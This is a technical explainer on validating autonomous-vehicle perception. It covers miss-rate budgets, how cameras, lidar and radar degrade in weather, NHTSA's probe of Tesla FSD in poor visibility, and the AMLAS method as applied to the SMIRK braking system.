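Developers often report how many objects a detector misses in single images, or frames. Multiplying the miss rates for successive images gives a rate per encounter only if the misses are independent. Say the car takes eight images of a pedestrian while it still has time to stop, the detector misses 10 percent of pedestrians in single images, and the car fails only when all eight images fail. If the misses were independent, the probability of failure would be 0.1 to the eighth power, or one in 100 million, and this mediocre detector would meet the budget exactly.

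The probabilities can't simply be multiplied, because the misses are not independent. Images taken a tenth of a second apart show almost the same scene, so if the detector misses a pedestrian in a grey coat against a grey wall once, it will probably do so eight times in a row. If just one pedestrian in 10,000 is this hard to detect, the true miss rate is about 10,000 times the budget.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025), the most careful derivation of this kind, has the same problem. It uses the example of a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "no entry" sign. The aircraft moves at up to 15.4 metres per second, the pilot takes 3 seconds to react and the brakes deliver 6 metres per second squared, so the aircraft needs about 66 metres to stop after a warning. The camera has to detect the sign from at most 85 metres. That leaves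 about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, in which the software examines 12 images.

The safety assessment allows the system to miss a sign in at most 2 out of 10,000 taxi operations. In Pai, the software confirms a sign when it detects it in at least 6 of 12 images, so the system fails if it misses the sign in 7 or more. If misses are independent, the binomial formula shows that the failure probability reaches 2 in 10,000 when the detector misses the sign in 12.4 percent of images. Pai sets the requirement at 10 percent, which leaves a margin by lowering the failure probability to about 0.5 in 10,000.

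But the detector can meet the 10 percent requirement and still fail far too often. If 1 percent of signs are so dirty that the detector misses them in 90 percent of images, and it misses the rest in about 9.2 percent, the average is still 10 percent. Yet the system fails on nearly every dirty sign, and so in about 1 operation in 100, which is 50 times the limit.

Pai acknowledges that successive images aren't independent but defends assuming that they are, because the assumption serves only to set requirements. To verify those requirements, testers must use realistic, correlated data. This defence works only if the testers also check the original limit of 2 in 10,000 on whole sequences of images. If they check only the 10 percent figure, they won't notice the problem with dirty signs.

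How strongly misses are correlated depends on their cause. Salay and colleagues treat errors caused by rain as independent from one image to the next, because the drops keep moving. If the paint of an oncoming car reflects a sensor's signal badly, the error persists for as long as the car is in view. (Water on the lens would persist too, so the assumption about rain needs checking for each sensor.)

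A better requirement limits the length of a run of misses. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) analyses a vehicle approaching a stopped car. The tracker loses the stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and the vehicle crashes if the run reaches fourteen. Thirteen misses scattered over the approach might do no harm. The tester should therefore count the approaches that contain a run of fourteen misses, rather than the images that contain a miss.

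### Errors that don't affect the plan

Many perception errors endanger nobody. For example, a vehicle can carry on safely if its detector misses a faster car that is pulling away ahead of it. Oboril and colleagues call an error safety-relevant only if it changes the planner's safety decision, either by causing a needless emergency manoeuvre or by preventing a necessary one. Suppose a car needs a gap of 50 metres to the vehicle ahead and the true gap is 40. If the perception system measures 60 metres, the planner wrongly classifies the gap as safe. If it measures 45, the measurement is still wrong, but the planner correctly identifies the need to respond.

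A safety-relevant error can cause a crash only in a dangerous traffic situation. Using drone recordings of German motorways, Oboril and colleagues estimate that a car spends about 20 percent of its time in such situations, typically when closing in on a slower vehicle or following one that brakes. A target of one severe collision in 10 million hours therefore allows one severe miss in 2 million hours.

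Oboril and colleagues also ran the calculation in reverse, starting from an academic lidar detector and 1.4 hours of recorded driving. The detector made three dangerous misses, lasting 17 frames in total. Counting every frame as a separate miss, they estimated a severe collision about every 0.4 hours. Counting three misses instead gives one every 2.3 hours. Neither figure is a prediction of a real robotaxi's performance, because the detector was a simple one and the researchers assumed that every missed vehicle was standing still. But the results from the same recording differ almost sixfold depending on what counts as one error. The researchers recognise this problem and plan to include the duration of errors in their model.

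Requirements must also limit false alarms, or a developer could meet any limit on missed detections with a car that brakes for everything. The limit on false alarms can be looser where they do less harm. In the motorway study, a one-second false alarm at 130 km/h could cause a serious rear-end collision only if the following vehicle was less than 20 metres behind.

### Dividing the budget

Salay and colleagues split a vehicle-level target into pieces small enough to test. They divide the highest acceptable probability of a crash caused by perception errors among the hazardous scenarios. For each scenario, they multiply how often it occurs, how often perception makes a dangerous sequence of errors in it, and how often such a sequence ends in a crash. For the last factor, a cautious developer can assume that every dangerous sequence causes a crash.

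They then divide the error rate by conditions that affect perception, such as darkness or glare. The illustrative figures below show this division for the budget of one dangerous miss in 100 million encounters, or 10 per billion.

| Condition | Share of encounters | Misses allowed per billion encounters in this condition | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary daylight | 80% | 5 | 4.0 |
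| Night | 19% | 20 | 3.8 |
| Low sun | 1% | 200 | 2.0 |
| All encounters | 100% | | 9.8 |

The detector stays within the budget even though it misses pedestrians 40 times as often in low sun as in ordinary daylight. An assessor might still consider that unreasonable and insist that the car slow down when the sun is low. The result also depends on the city. If low sun accounted for 3 percent of encounters and ordinary daylight for 78 percent, the total would be almost 14 per billion, which would exceed the budget.

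Once a developer has a rate for each condition, it can divide the rate among the camera, lidar and radar, as BMW's engineers did. A retrained detector needs new test results, but the structure of this budget stays the same.

The developer also has to reserve part of the budget for scenarios that nobody has thought of. Salay and colleagues suggest basing this reserve on NHTSA's catalogue of pre-crash situations, which covers 99.4 percent of reported light-vehicle crashes and leaves out the other 0.6 percent. They note that this assumes crash data from human drivers applies to automated vehicles. That assumption is doubtful, because an ADS can fail in ways that people don't, as Uber's did in Tempe.

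### Can perception have requirements of its own?

All of these numbers depend on the planner. If it slows to 30 km/h near pedestrians, the car needs a detection range of 10 metres instead of 23. A planner that keeps longer gaps will get into fewer dangerous situations, and Oboril and colleagues concede that their 20 percent figure comes from human drivers and could be higher or lower for an automated vehicle. They also leave out planning errors, assuming that Mobileye's own formal safety model prevents them. In some of its experiments, the intersection study instead assumes a planner that copes perfectly with timely detections but can fail after a late one. Some engineers might conclude that only the complete vehicle can have meaningful safety requirements.

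In *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021) found no common method for testing whether perception is good enough for safe driving. They see a possible model in ISO 26262, which lets a supplier develop a part without knowing which vehicle will use it. The supplier states its assumptions about the vehicle, and the buyer checks that they hold.

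*Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories* (2023) reduces the dependence on a particular planner. It starts from the minimum behaviour that any acceptable planner must show and counts an object as relevant if that behaviour requires an action, such as braking. This should work for a planner that reacts only to what the minimum covers, but a planner that also relies on, say, where a pedestrian is looking can make mistakes that the minimum doesn't account for.

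The objection rules out a universal certificate for a pedestrian detector, but a developer can still set requirements for perception if it records the planner assumptions behind them. The 23-metre range is valid for a planner that drives no faster than 50 km/h and brakes at 6 metres per second squared after a half-second delay. If a software update raises the top speed to 60 km/h, the required range increases to about 31 metres, and the developer has to test the detector again.

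An end-to-end system may have no separate perception output. Its developer can still require the car to stop from 50 km/h for a pedestrian 23 metres ahead, but has to test that requirement on the complete system and can't reduce the work by testing perception separately.

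## Testing sensors in rain, fog, darkness and dirt

At 50 km/h, the car in the earlier example has to detect a pedestrian from at least 23 metres away. Rain, fog, darkness and dirt weaken a sensor's signal before software can process it, so a sensor that easily reaches 23 metres on a clear day may fall short on a foggy one. A developer who wants to include fog in the ODD first has to measure how much range each sensor loses in fog.

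*Automated Driving Sensor Testing Vehicle* (Hohl, Milojevic and colleagues, 2021) describes one of the few public experiments that put all three main types of sensor on the same car. Researchers at Empa, a Swiss federal laboratory, fitted a Lexus with a Mobileye camera, a Delphi radar and a Velodyne lidar. During 2020 they drove it around a small track in sun, rain, fog and snow, and again with dirt, leaves and tyre dust on the sensors. METAS, the Swiss metrology institute, also tested the sensors in its laboratory. For the camera and radar, the main measure was the miss rate, the share of measurements in which a sensor failed to report an object that was there. All three products are now old, so the figures are more useful for understanding how sensors fail than for judging current models.

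### Cameras

A camera depends on light from other sources. At night, fewer photons reach each pixel, and random noise makes up more of the image. A longer exposure gathers more light, but at 50 km/h the car moves 14 centimetres in a hundredth of a second, which blurs nearby objects. Low sun and oncoming headlights drive pixels to their maximum value, and a pedestrian in that part of the image disappears.

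Fog scatters the light coming from an object and makes the whole scene look greyer. Meteorologists define visibility, roughly, as the distance at which a dark object keeps only 5 percent of its contrast with the sky. At half that distance, the object keeps about 22 percent.

In the Swiss tests, the camera tracked a walking pedestrian almost 100 percent of the time in good light and not at all in bad light. It almost never missed a parked van in sunshine, but at 30 to 40 metres its miss rate rose to about 60 percent in rain and was even higher in snow. Fog made almost no difference. Hohl and colleagues suspect that the fog was too thin to matter within 50 metres, but they had no measurements of its density, so an assessor couldn't use the result to decide how much fog an ODD should allow.

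The camera also missed a child-sized mannequin more often than an adult-sized one, and beyond 20 metres it overestimated the distance to the child mannequin. This was probably because its software calculated distance using an adult's height. A child 1.2 metres tall at 30 metres looks as tall in the image as a 1.8-metre adult at 45 metres, and a car that overestimates the distance may brake too late.

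### Lidar

Lidar supplies its own light, so it works in the dark, but fog weakens its pulses on the way out and again on the way back. If V is the visibility, about e^(−3d/V) of the light remains after a distance d, and about e^(−6d/V) after the round trip. For a target at half the visibility distance, fog removes about 95 percent of the signal. The echo from a target that fills the beam also weakens with the square of the distance, even in clear air.

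We can roughly estimate from these two effects how much range a lidar loses in fog. The table is calculated for a lidar that can just detect a dark target at 80 metres in clear air. The last column gives the highest speed from which the car can stop within the lidar's range, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared.

| Visibility | Lidar range | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
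| Clear air | 80 m | 101 km/h |
| 200 m | 42 m | 71 km/h |
| 100 m | 31 m | 60 km/h |
| 50 m | 22 m | 48 km/h |

At a visibility of 50 metres, this lidar's range falls just short of the 23 metres the car needs to stop from 50 km/h. Real results could be worse, because fog also reflects some of the pulse straight back, which can produce false echoes, and a damp road lengthens the braking distance.

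Wet surfaces can matter more than the drops in the air. When Hohl and colleagues drove in rain, the lidar returned far fewer points from the road, apparently because the film of water on a zebra crossing reflected the pulses away like a mirror. Fog left fewer gaps in the lidar data than rain did. One day, wet snow stuck to the front of the lidar and blocked a quarter of its view. On another, smaller, drier flakes didn't stick, so describing a test condition only as "snow" is too vague.

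The target's colour had a bigger effect than any of this weather. The researchers drove towards large wooden panels painted white, grey and black. The white and grey panels returned about as many points as theory predicts in all conditions, but the black one often returned too few, even at close range. Further tests, including those at METAS, indicated that the lidar could miss a dark surface unless the beam hit it squarely, and that gloss paint made this worse. Testing only with a matt grey panel facing the sensor would not reveal the problem.

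### Radar

Car radars mostly operate at around 77 GHz, a wavelength of about 4 millimetres. Fog droplets are far too small to disturb these waves much, but large raindrops are about as wide as the wavelength and absorb and scatter some of the signal. Standard propagation models predict a loss of roughly 10 decibels per kilometre in each direction in rain of 25 millimetres an hour. For a target 100 metres away, the signal loses about 2 decibels, or a little over a third of its power, on the way there and back. Because a radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, this loss shortens the radar's range by only about 10 percent.

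The actual loss depends on the size of the drops as well as the rain rate. The Met Office and National Physical Laboratory's *Assessing the ODD of AV perception sensors with confidence* (2024) reports calculations by Britain's weather service and its measurement institute for drop sizes recorded across the country. The same rain rate produced a wide range of losses, because it can consist of many small drops or fewer large ones. If a shower doubled the loss in the example above, the radar's range would fall from 100 metres to about 83 instead of 90. An ODD that mentions only millimetres per hour can't distinguish between the two. (The instruments measured the drops, and the researchers calculated the radar loss from them, treating each drop as a sphere.)

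Radar performed best across the weather conditions tested in Switzerland. It missed the van less than 10 percent of the time in sun, rain, fog and snow, at distances from 5 to 70 metres. With a dirty sensor, however, its miss rate rose to 90 percent at 40 to 50 metres, then fell at longer range. Hohl and colleagues couldn't explain this, though a leaf may have covered the part of the radar that faced the van. They planned to repeat the test.

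The radar had more trouble with pedestrians, even in good weather. It repeatedly lost a person who walked near metal containers, fences or certain building fronts, and reported objects that weren't there. A test on an empty track would not have revealed this weakness.

### Heat, ageing, misalignment and interference

Heat adds noise to camera images and can reduce a laser's output. If an ageing laser loses 20 percent of its power, a lidar that once reached 80 metres in clear air will reach about 72. Years of grit and sunlight can also scratch or cloud the lidar's window.

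A minor parking collision can turn a sensor slightly without breaking it. An error of one degree shifts the measured position of an object 50 metres away by almost 0.9 metres, enough to make a pedestrian on the kerb appear to be in the road, or the reverse. To locate the pedestrian to within 50 centimetres, the requirement mentioned earlier, the sensor must be aligned to better than 0.6 degrees even if it makes no other errors.

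Interference comes from sensors on other vehicles. A radar on an overlapping frequency can drown out a weak echo or create a false one, and a lidar can register another lidar's pulse as its own. The Swiss study left both ageing and interference for later work. A certificate based on testing one new sensor by itself would not cover them either.

### Where to run the tests

In a laboratory, the tester can place a target of known reflectivity at an exact distance and angle and repeat the measurement as often as necessary. DIN SAE SPEC 91471, a specification from the German standards body and SAE International, sets out common methods for assessing automotive lidars. ISO 16750 covers how vehicle electronics withstand heat, cold, vibration and chemicals. A sensor can survive these conditions and still have too little range in fog, so a buyer needs both kinds of test.

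In a fog or climate chamber, the tester can hold the temperature steady, thicken the fog in steps and find the point at which the sensor stops detecting the target. But chambers are usually too short to test long ranges directly, and their walls reflect radar. The artificial droplets may also differ in size from natural ones, and they settle or evaporate during the test.

Sprinklers over a track allow testers to run a complete moving car on a wet road and control when the rain starts and roughly how heavy it is. However, large drops that fall from a few metres up don't reach their natural speed, and the nozzles determine drop size. Given the British findings on drop sizes, a sprinkler that delivers exactly 25 mm/h may still weaken a radar signal by the wrong amount. Also, if only 30 metres of track have sprinklers, a radar signal travelling to a target 100 metres away passes through less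 than a third of the rain it would meet in a natural shower.

*Proof of Concept Study* (Jones, Dudley and colleagues, 2020) describes where rain can interfere: as a film of water on the target, as spray from the road, as drops falling between the target and the sensor, and as a film on the sensor itself. Testers should therefore record what was wet, along with the rain rate and drop size. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a poor result came from rain in the air or from a drop on the lens.

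Testing in natural weather avoids the need to simulate it, but the tester has to wait for the right conditions. The Met Office and National Physical Laboratory ran an outdoor site at Cardington in England for about two years. They pointed many cameras, lidars and radars at fixed targets and surrounded them with weather instruments. On 20 October 2022 the site had a torrential downpour, then moderate rain and then fog overnight. A lidar measured three identical targets, at 16, 53 and 69 metres, in practically the same weather. At times the signal from one target rose while another's fell and the third's didn't change. The researchers suspect that condensation on the targets or the sensor and small differences in viewing angle contributed to these discrepancies.

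Two years of measurement did not produce a simple formula for predicting a lidar signal from a weather report. This makes it very difficult to give a single range in fog, such as 40 metres, on a data sheet. The Met Office and National Physical Laboratory conclude that fully explaining the signal would need many more inputs than current descriptions of the operational design domain (ODD) contain. They recommend keeping the description simple enough to use and stating how uncertain the result is.

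Cardington has grass where a road would be, so it can't show the effect of a wet road surface. It is also flat and low-lying and is unlikely to get much snow. In the calculations, rain at Cardington never weakened the radar signal more than the usual formula predicts, but some rain elsewhere in Britain did. The researchers think this is because the site gets no mountain rain. A radar that passed there might do worse in the Scottish Highlands.

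The two institutes have planned a site with a road surface in Teddington and have considered a mobile site for other climates. TechWorks' *Why are we testing perception sensors in winter conditions* describes the British project Sim4CAMSens, which is testing radar, cameras and lidar in winter weather. Long drives on public roads also expose sensors to vibration, traffic and spray, but the tester can't repeat the same storm after changing the sensor.

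Suppliers can't test every new model outdoors for two years. Jones and colleagues therefore propose linking the different kinds of test, following an earlier feasibility study by Connected Places Catapult and the National Physical Laboratory, *Performance Testing for Sensors in Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*. In the version the Met Office and National Physical Laboratory describe, a well-understood reference sensor would stay outdoors for years while a similar one was tested in an artificial-weather facility. The tester could use any difference between their results in nominally identical rain to work out how far the artificial rain departed from real rain. The tester could then run a new sensor beside the reference sensor in the facility for a few days and estimate its outdoor performance from the comparison. This seems the most practical way to test sensors quickly, though the correction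 for artificial rain may not apply to a sensor that works differently from the reference.

The measurements can also feed simulations. Japan's DIVP project models how light and radio waves travel from an object to the sensor and compares the simulated signals with real ones. Such a simulator should vary its weather inputs across their range of uncertainty, because a single simulated rain signal would suggest false precision.

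### Could a sensor have its own certificate?

A certificate would spare suppliers repeated tests and help small vehicle makers that have no fog chamber. An independent laboratory could also reveal when a sensor had been tested under favorable conditions, such as with a white target on a cool day.

The way a vehicle maker installs a sensor can change its range from that measured in the laboratory. A radar often sits behind a painted bumper, and metallic paint can weaken its signal. Wipers help keep a camera behind the windscreen clear, but one on the side of the car may depend on its own washer. A lidar collects more spray when it is mounted low down.

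Firmware, the software built into the sensor, can also affect detection. If a supplier lowers the signal level needed to report an object, the sensor's range will increase, but it will probably produce more false detections. The certificate should therefore name the firmware version and expire when an update affects detection.

The software that processes sensor data further complicates testing, and Hohl and colleagues concluded that "algorithm and sensor cannot always be considered separately." In the Swiss tests, snow made the lidar data noisy and blocked part of the sensor's view, yet the program that located the car by matching this data to a map always found a match. The same data might have been useless for detecting a child. The researchers could not examine the Mobileye camera's raw images because the unit supplied only its software's conclusions. When the camera missed nearby pedestrians,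 they suspected motion blur but could not check.

Test targets have a similar limitation. The Swiss researchers didn't use their mannequins to judge the radar, because a mannequin reflects radar waves differently from a human body. Certifying pedestrian detection would require a target that produces readings similar to a person's on the type of sensor being tested.

Certifying a sensor separately from the vehicle is feasible if the certificate covers measured performance rather than fitness for driving. Approving the sensor "for use in fog" would go beyond what the tests show. The certificate could state that a lidar with a certain firmware version, behind a clean window, detected a specified dark panel at 80 metres in clear air and at 31 metres in fog of measured density, with the uncertainty of each figure. The vehicle maker would repeat a few of these measurements with the sensor installed,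 then dirty it and test the washer.

### How a vehicle recognises that its sensors are failing

A vehicle also has to detect when conditions have become too bad for its sensors. The Met Office and National Physical Laboratory distinguish two methods. The vehicle can measure the weather, for example with a rain sensor, and compare it with the limits of the ODD, or it can monitor its sensors for signs of degraded performance. The first method won't detect mud on a lidar on a dry day, and the second may react only after the sensor has lost range, so a careful designer would use both.

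Monitoring a sensor is difficult because a blocked lidar and an empty road can both produce few echoes. Software can look for things that should be there, such as the road surface just ahead or a building on the map, and it can check whether a radar detects a vehicle that the camera has missed. But a single indicator may not be enough. The Swiss map-matching program scored how badly the lidar data fitted the map, and the score averaged 0.71 in heavy snow, 0.45 in light snow and rain, and 0.60 on one bright, clear October morning. An alarm set to go off in the light snow would also have gone off that morning.

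Both the weather measurement and the limit beyond which a sensor no longer works well enough are uncertain. Suppose tests put that limit at 10 mm/h of rain, with a standard deviation of 2 mm/h, and the car's rain sensor has a standard deviation of 1 mm/h. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the combined standard deviation is √(2² + 1²), or about 2.2 mm/h. To be 99 percent sure that it is still within the true limit, the car has to start leaving its ODD when it measures 4.8 mm/h. A perfect rain sensor would raise this threshold to only 5.3 mm/h, while better testing that halved the uncertainty about the limit would raise it to 6.7 mm/h. The Met Office and National Physical Laboratory compare the situation to driving with a good speedometer on a road with too few speed-limit signs.

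The vehicle also needs time and space to respond. At 100 km/h it covers 28 metres a second. If it takes two seconds to recognise a fog bank and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the most that the EU rules normally envisage, it needs about 152 metres to stop. In fog with 200 metres' visibility, the lidar in the earlier table reaches only 42 metres. The vehicle therefore has to slow down as its sensors' range begins to shrink, before it reaches the limit of its ODD. Stopping in the lane may also be dangerous, because drivers behind can't see well.

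UN Regulation No. 157 requires Level 3 lane-keeping systems to detect conditions that shorten their sensing range. An assessor can test this by covering part of a sensor, spraying it with dirty water or driving into artificial fog, then timing the system's response. The tests should include gradual changes, because a film of dirt that builds up over an hour may never trigger an alarm designed for a sudden blockage.

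### Tesla's cameras in glare and dust

The fullest public evidence on failures of this kind comes from Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system, which requires the driver to watch the road. Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. It added software to detect when poor visibility was impairing the cameras and to warn the driver. NHTSA began investigating that software in October 2024 after four crashes.

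By March 2026 NHTSA had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in reduced visibility. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) reports that the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. It also describes other crashes in similar conditions in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA is examining whether six more incidents are related, according to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*.

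Tesla began work on an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash from the previous November. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. The company has also said that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. In March, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had introduced the technique or which cars had it.

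The nine Tesla crashes suggest that a system can lose much of its vision in ordinary weather without detecting the loss. At Level 2 an attentive driver may notice the glare and brake, but a Level 4 vehicle has no such backup. The Zoox recall over heavy smoke concerned a similar weakness in a driverless fleet. Nine crashes among millions of cars don't establish how often Tesla's system fails, and NHTSA believes that limitations in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. The crashes also don't prove that cameras with radar would have done better, because NHTSA hasn't published a comparison.

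On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a step it must take before it can seek a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). In July the agency asked Tesla for much of the information that an assessor of any automated vehicle would want. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) requests the greatest distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. NHTSA also asked how long the system takes to recognise that something is obscuring its view, alert the driver and disengage, and which conditions it can't recognise at all. The agency also asked about an internal Tesla document, "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what the company knew about the limits of using cameras alone.

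Tesla had until 12 August to answer the questions about distances and response times. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave the company until 23 September to answer eight others, including those on the individual crashes and the radar document. As of early December 2026, the agency had announced neither a recall nor the end of the investigation.

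## Validating the neural networks that detect and classify objects

Even when a vehicle's sensors capture a pedestrian clearly, its neural network may fail to recognise her. Assessors can't tell from the network's weights whether it will recognise her, so they need evidence of how the developer trained it and how it performed in tests. The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) sets out what that evidence should contain.

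*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work of assuring a network's safety into six stages. The developer decides what the network must do for the vehicle to be safe, turns this into measurable requirements, collects data, trains the network, verifies it on new data and builds it into the vehicle. At each stage the developer writes part of a safety argument and attaches the evidence. If something fails late in the process, the team returns to an earlier stage. The method is mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples, as most object detectors do. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to software that learns by trial and error.

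AMLAS takes the vehicle's safety requirements as given, so a team can follow every step and still produce an unsafe detector if those requirements are too lax.

### SMIRK: a worked example

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs only in a simulator. York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy lists this work among the example uses in its introduction to the method, *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. SMIRK is a Level 1 system, so a driver remains responsible, but its detector does much the same job as a robotaxi's. The team published the code, the data and the full safety case, so outsiders can check the argument.

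When SMIRK's radar finds an object that the car will hit within four seconds, the software passes the latest camera image to a neural network called YOLOv5, which draws a box around any pedestrian it detects. A second network, the monitor, checks whether the contents of the box resemble the training data. Simple rules then reject implausible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes these checks, the car brakes at full force.

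The team kept the ODD as small as possible. SMIRK drives at up to 70 km/h on single-lane country roads with clear markings and open green fields on either side. The weather is clear, the sun is overhead and the sensors are clean. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h. Pedestrians sitting or lying on the road are outside the requirements.

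SMIRK's hazard analysis identified two dangers, missing a pedestrian and braking for something that isn't one. The team rated a missed pedestrian as easy to control, because the driver can brake, and unnecessary braking as very hard to control, because the driver can't counteract it. This helps explain why SMIRK has a monitor that only cancels braking. Nobody in a driverless taxi can make up for a missed pedestrian, so a developer who copied SMIRK's design into one would wrongly put preventing unnecessary braking ahead of detecting pedestrians.

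SMIRK's requirements allow the detector to miss pedestrians in up to 7 percent of images within 50 metres. Others limit false detections and runs of misses, and the system must locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres and process ten images a second. The team adapted most of these figures from earlier research. None was derived from a target like the one calculated earlier for a robotaxi, which allowed one dangerous miss in 100 million encounters.

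### Specifying and labelling the data

A network learns what a pedestrian is from its training data, so the data serves in large part as the specification. Under AMLAS, the developer states requirements for the data's relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. For SMIRK, relevant images had to show roads within the ODD from the position of the car's camera. To be complete, the data had to cover pedestrians at distances from 10 to 100 metres, at speeds from standing still to running, and from every angle at which the camera could see an upright person.

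Developers can check whether a data set is complete by counting the pictures it has for each combination of features. Hawkins and colleagues describe a detector for 43 types of road sign, with seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, which gives 16,856 combinations. Few developers could collect pictures of them all, but the count will show which are missing, such as a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. The developer then has to find some or explain why the gap is acceptable.

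Whether a dataset is balanced depends on what the developer compares it with. In the Swedish statistics that Borg and colleagues used, people under 20 accounted for 27 percent of pedestrian accidents but only 12 percent of fatal ones. The team roughly matched the share in fatal accidents, so one of its eight simulated pedestrians was a child. Matching the share in all accidents would have required about twice as many children. Either choice is defensible, but an assessor should expect a written reason for it.

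SMIRK's simulator labels its images automatically, using the position of every pedestrian in the scene. People draw the bounding boxes on real footage, and they make mistakes. Hawkins and colleagues cite a medical study in which a model made 30 percent fewer errors after specialists resolved their disagreements about the labels instead of taking a majority vote.

For a pedestrian detector, the worst labelling error is an overlooked person. If both the annotator and the network miss someone in dark clothing, the test counts the image as a success. People whom annotators overlook are probably also hard for the network to detect, so labelling errors can make a detector look better than it is on the cases it handles worst. A sensible check is to have a second team relabel a sample of dark and cluttered images, using lidar to find people the first team missed.

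### Separating training from testing

AMLAS requires three sets of data. Developers train and tune the network on the development data and compare candidate networks on the internal test data. A separate team keeps the verification data and uses it only when the developers think the network is ready for release. That team should look for realistic ways to make the network fail, and it should keep its images secret from the developers. A developer who sees a failed image can train the network to pass that image without fixing the underlying weakness. For the same reason, a verification set loses much of its value once developers have studied the images that the network failed on.

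Careless splitting can undermine the separation between training and test data. A camera that takes ten images a second produces long runs of nearly identical images. If a developer shuffles them and sets a fifth aside for testing, almost every test image will closely resemble one in the training data, and the network can score well by memorizing the training images.

The SMIRK team avoided this by using different simulated people in each dataset. Three adults appeared only in the development data and two others only in the internal test data. The verification data contained a businesswoman, a boy and a male road worker, none of whom had appeared in the network's training data. One company led the training, and engineers from another led the verification.

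An assessor should consider how varied the images in a test set are, as well as how many there are. SMIRK's verification set has 208,884 images, but they show only three pedestrians on 1,848 walks. A thousand more images of the same walks would add very little evidence.

### The training record

The developer also has to keep a log of the decisions made during training and the reasons for them. SMIRK's log records that the team trained the detector for ten passes through the training data, started without previously trained weights and set a confidence threshold of 0.448. The detector gives each possible pedestrian a confidence score and ignores those below the threshold. The team chose 0.448 because it produced one false detection per 1,000 images on part of the development data. A lower threshold would have found more pedestrians but also produced more false detections. The choice of threshold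 therefore affects safety, and without the log an assessor might never learn who made it or why.

### What the verification found

The table shows the main results on the verification data, with the limits as the team first wrote them.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
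| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK with its monitor doesn't meet the last requirement as originally written, although Borg and colleagues conclude that it meets them all. The requirement allows no more than 1 percent of five-image runs to have more than one miss, but they use a limit of 3 percent in their results. Under the original limits, the detector alone fails the requirement on false detections, and the detector with the monitor fails the one on runs of misses. The change may be a slip in the paper, and it matters little for a simulator. In the safety case for a real vehicle, an assessor would have to find out whether someone had relaxed the limit after seeing the results.

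The 96.1 percent in the first row is a share of all images, including those with no pedestrian. Of the images that contained a pedestrian within 80 metres, the detector got 99.9 percent right.

The team then tested the complete system in 25 pedestrian scenarios, selected from 2,430 possible combinations so that every pair of conditions occurred together at least once. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 but still hit the pedestrian in two. In one of these, the pedestrian started 20 metres ahead, ran towards a car travelling at 58 km/h and was hit at almost full speed. Perception had met all its requirements. Only a lower speed beforehand, which SMIRK does not control, could have helped.

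Borg and colleagues acknowledge several limits in their evidence. The simulated scenes hardly vary apart from moving clouds, so the network has been exposed to very few objects that aren't pedestrians. All the children are boys, and every pedestrian has the same radar signature. The team warns that a more realistic radar model might have changed the results, and says nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

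### Why average precision is a poor measure of safety

Researchers usually compare detectors by average precision. A detection counts as correct if the predicted box overlaps the true one closely enough. In SMIRK's tests, the area the two boxes shared had to be at least half the total area they covered. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds. As the confidence threshold falls, recall rises and precision usually drops. Average precision averages precision over all levels of recall, and mean average precision, or mAP, averages the result over several object classes.

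Average precision is useful for choosing between two network designs, but it is a poor measure of whether a car will stop. It summarises performance across all confidence thresholds, while a car runs at only one. It gives a missed pedestrian at 15 metres the same weight as one at 90. It also penalises badly drawn boxes. Many of SMIRK's "false" detections were real children far away whose boxes didn't match the labelled ones closely enough, and braking for them would have been correct.

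A breakdown of the verification results shows how much they can differ from the average. The last two columns give the share of pedestrians found, at all distances.

| Pedestrians | Average precision, detector alone | Found by detector alone | Found with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.994 | 97.9% | 96.5% |
| Businesswoman | 0.995 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Road worker | 0.995 | 99.9% | 96.2% |
| Child | 0.988 | 93.9% | 93.6% |
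| Anyone at the edge of the image | 0.929 | 84.0% | 78.1% |

The detector missed 16 percent of the pedestrians who were partly outside the image. Such pedestrians appeared in only 1,031 images, about 0.5 percent of the total. Missing all of them would have lowered the overall share of pedestrians detected only from 97.9 to 97.5 percent. Yet someone entering the image from the side may be about to step in front of the car. The detector missed 165 pedestrians at the edge of the image and 165 within 50 metres, which suggests that nearly all the nearby pedestrians it missed were at the edge.

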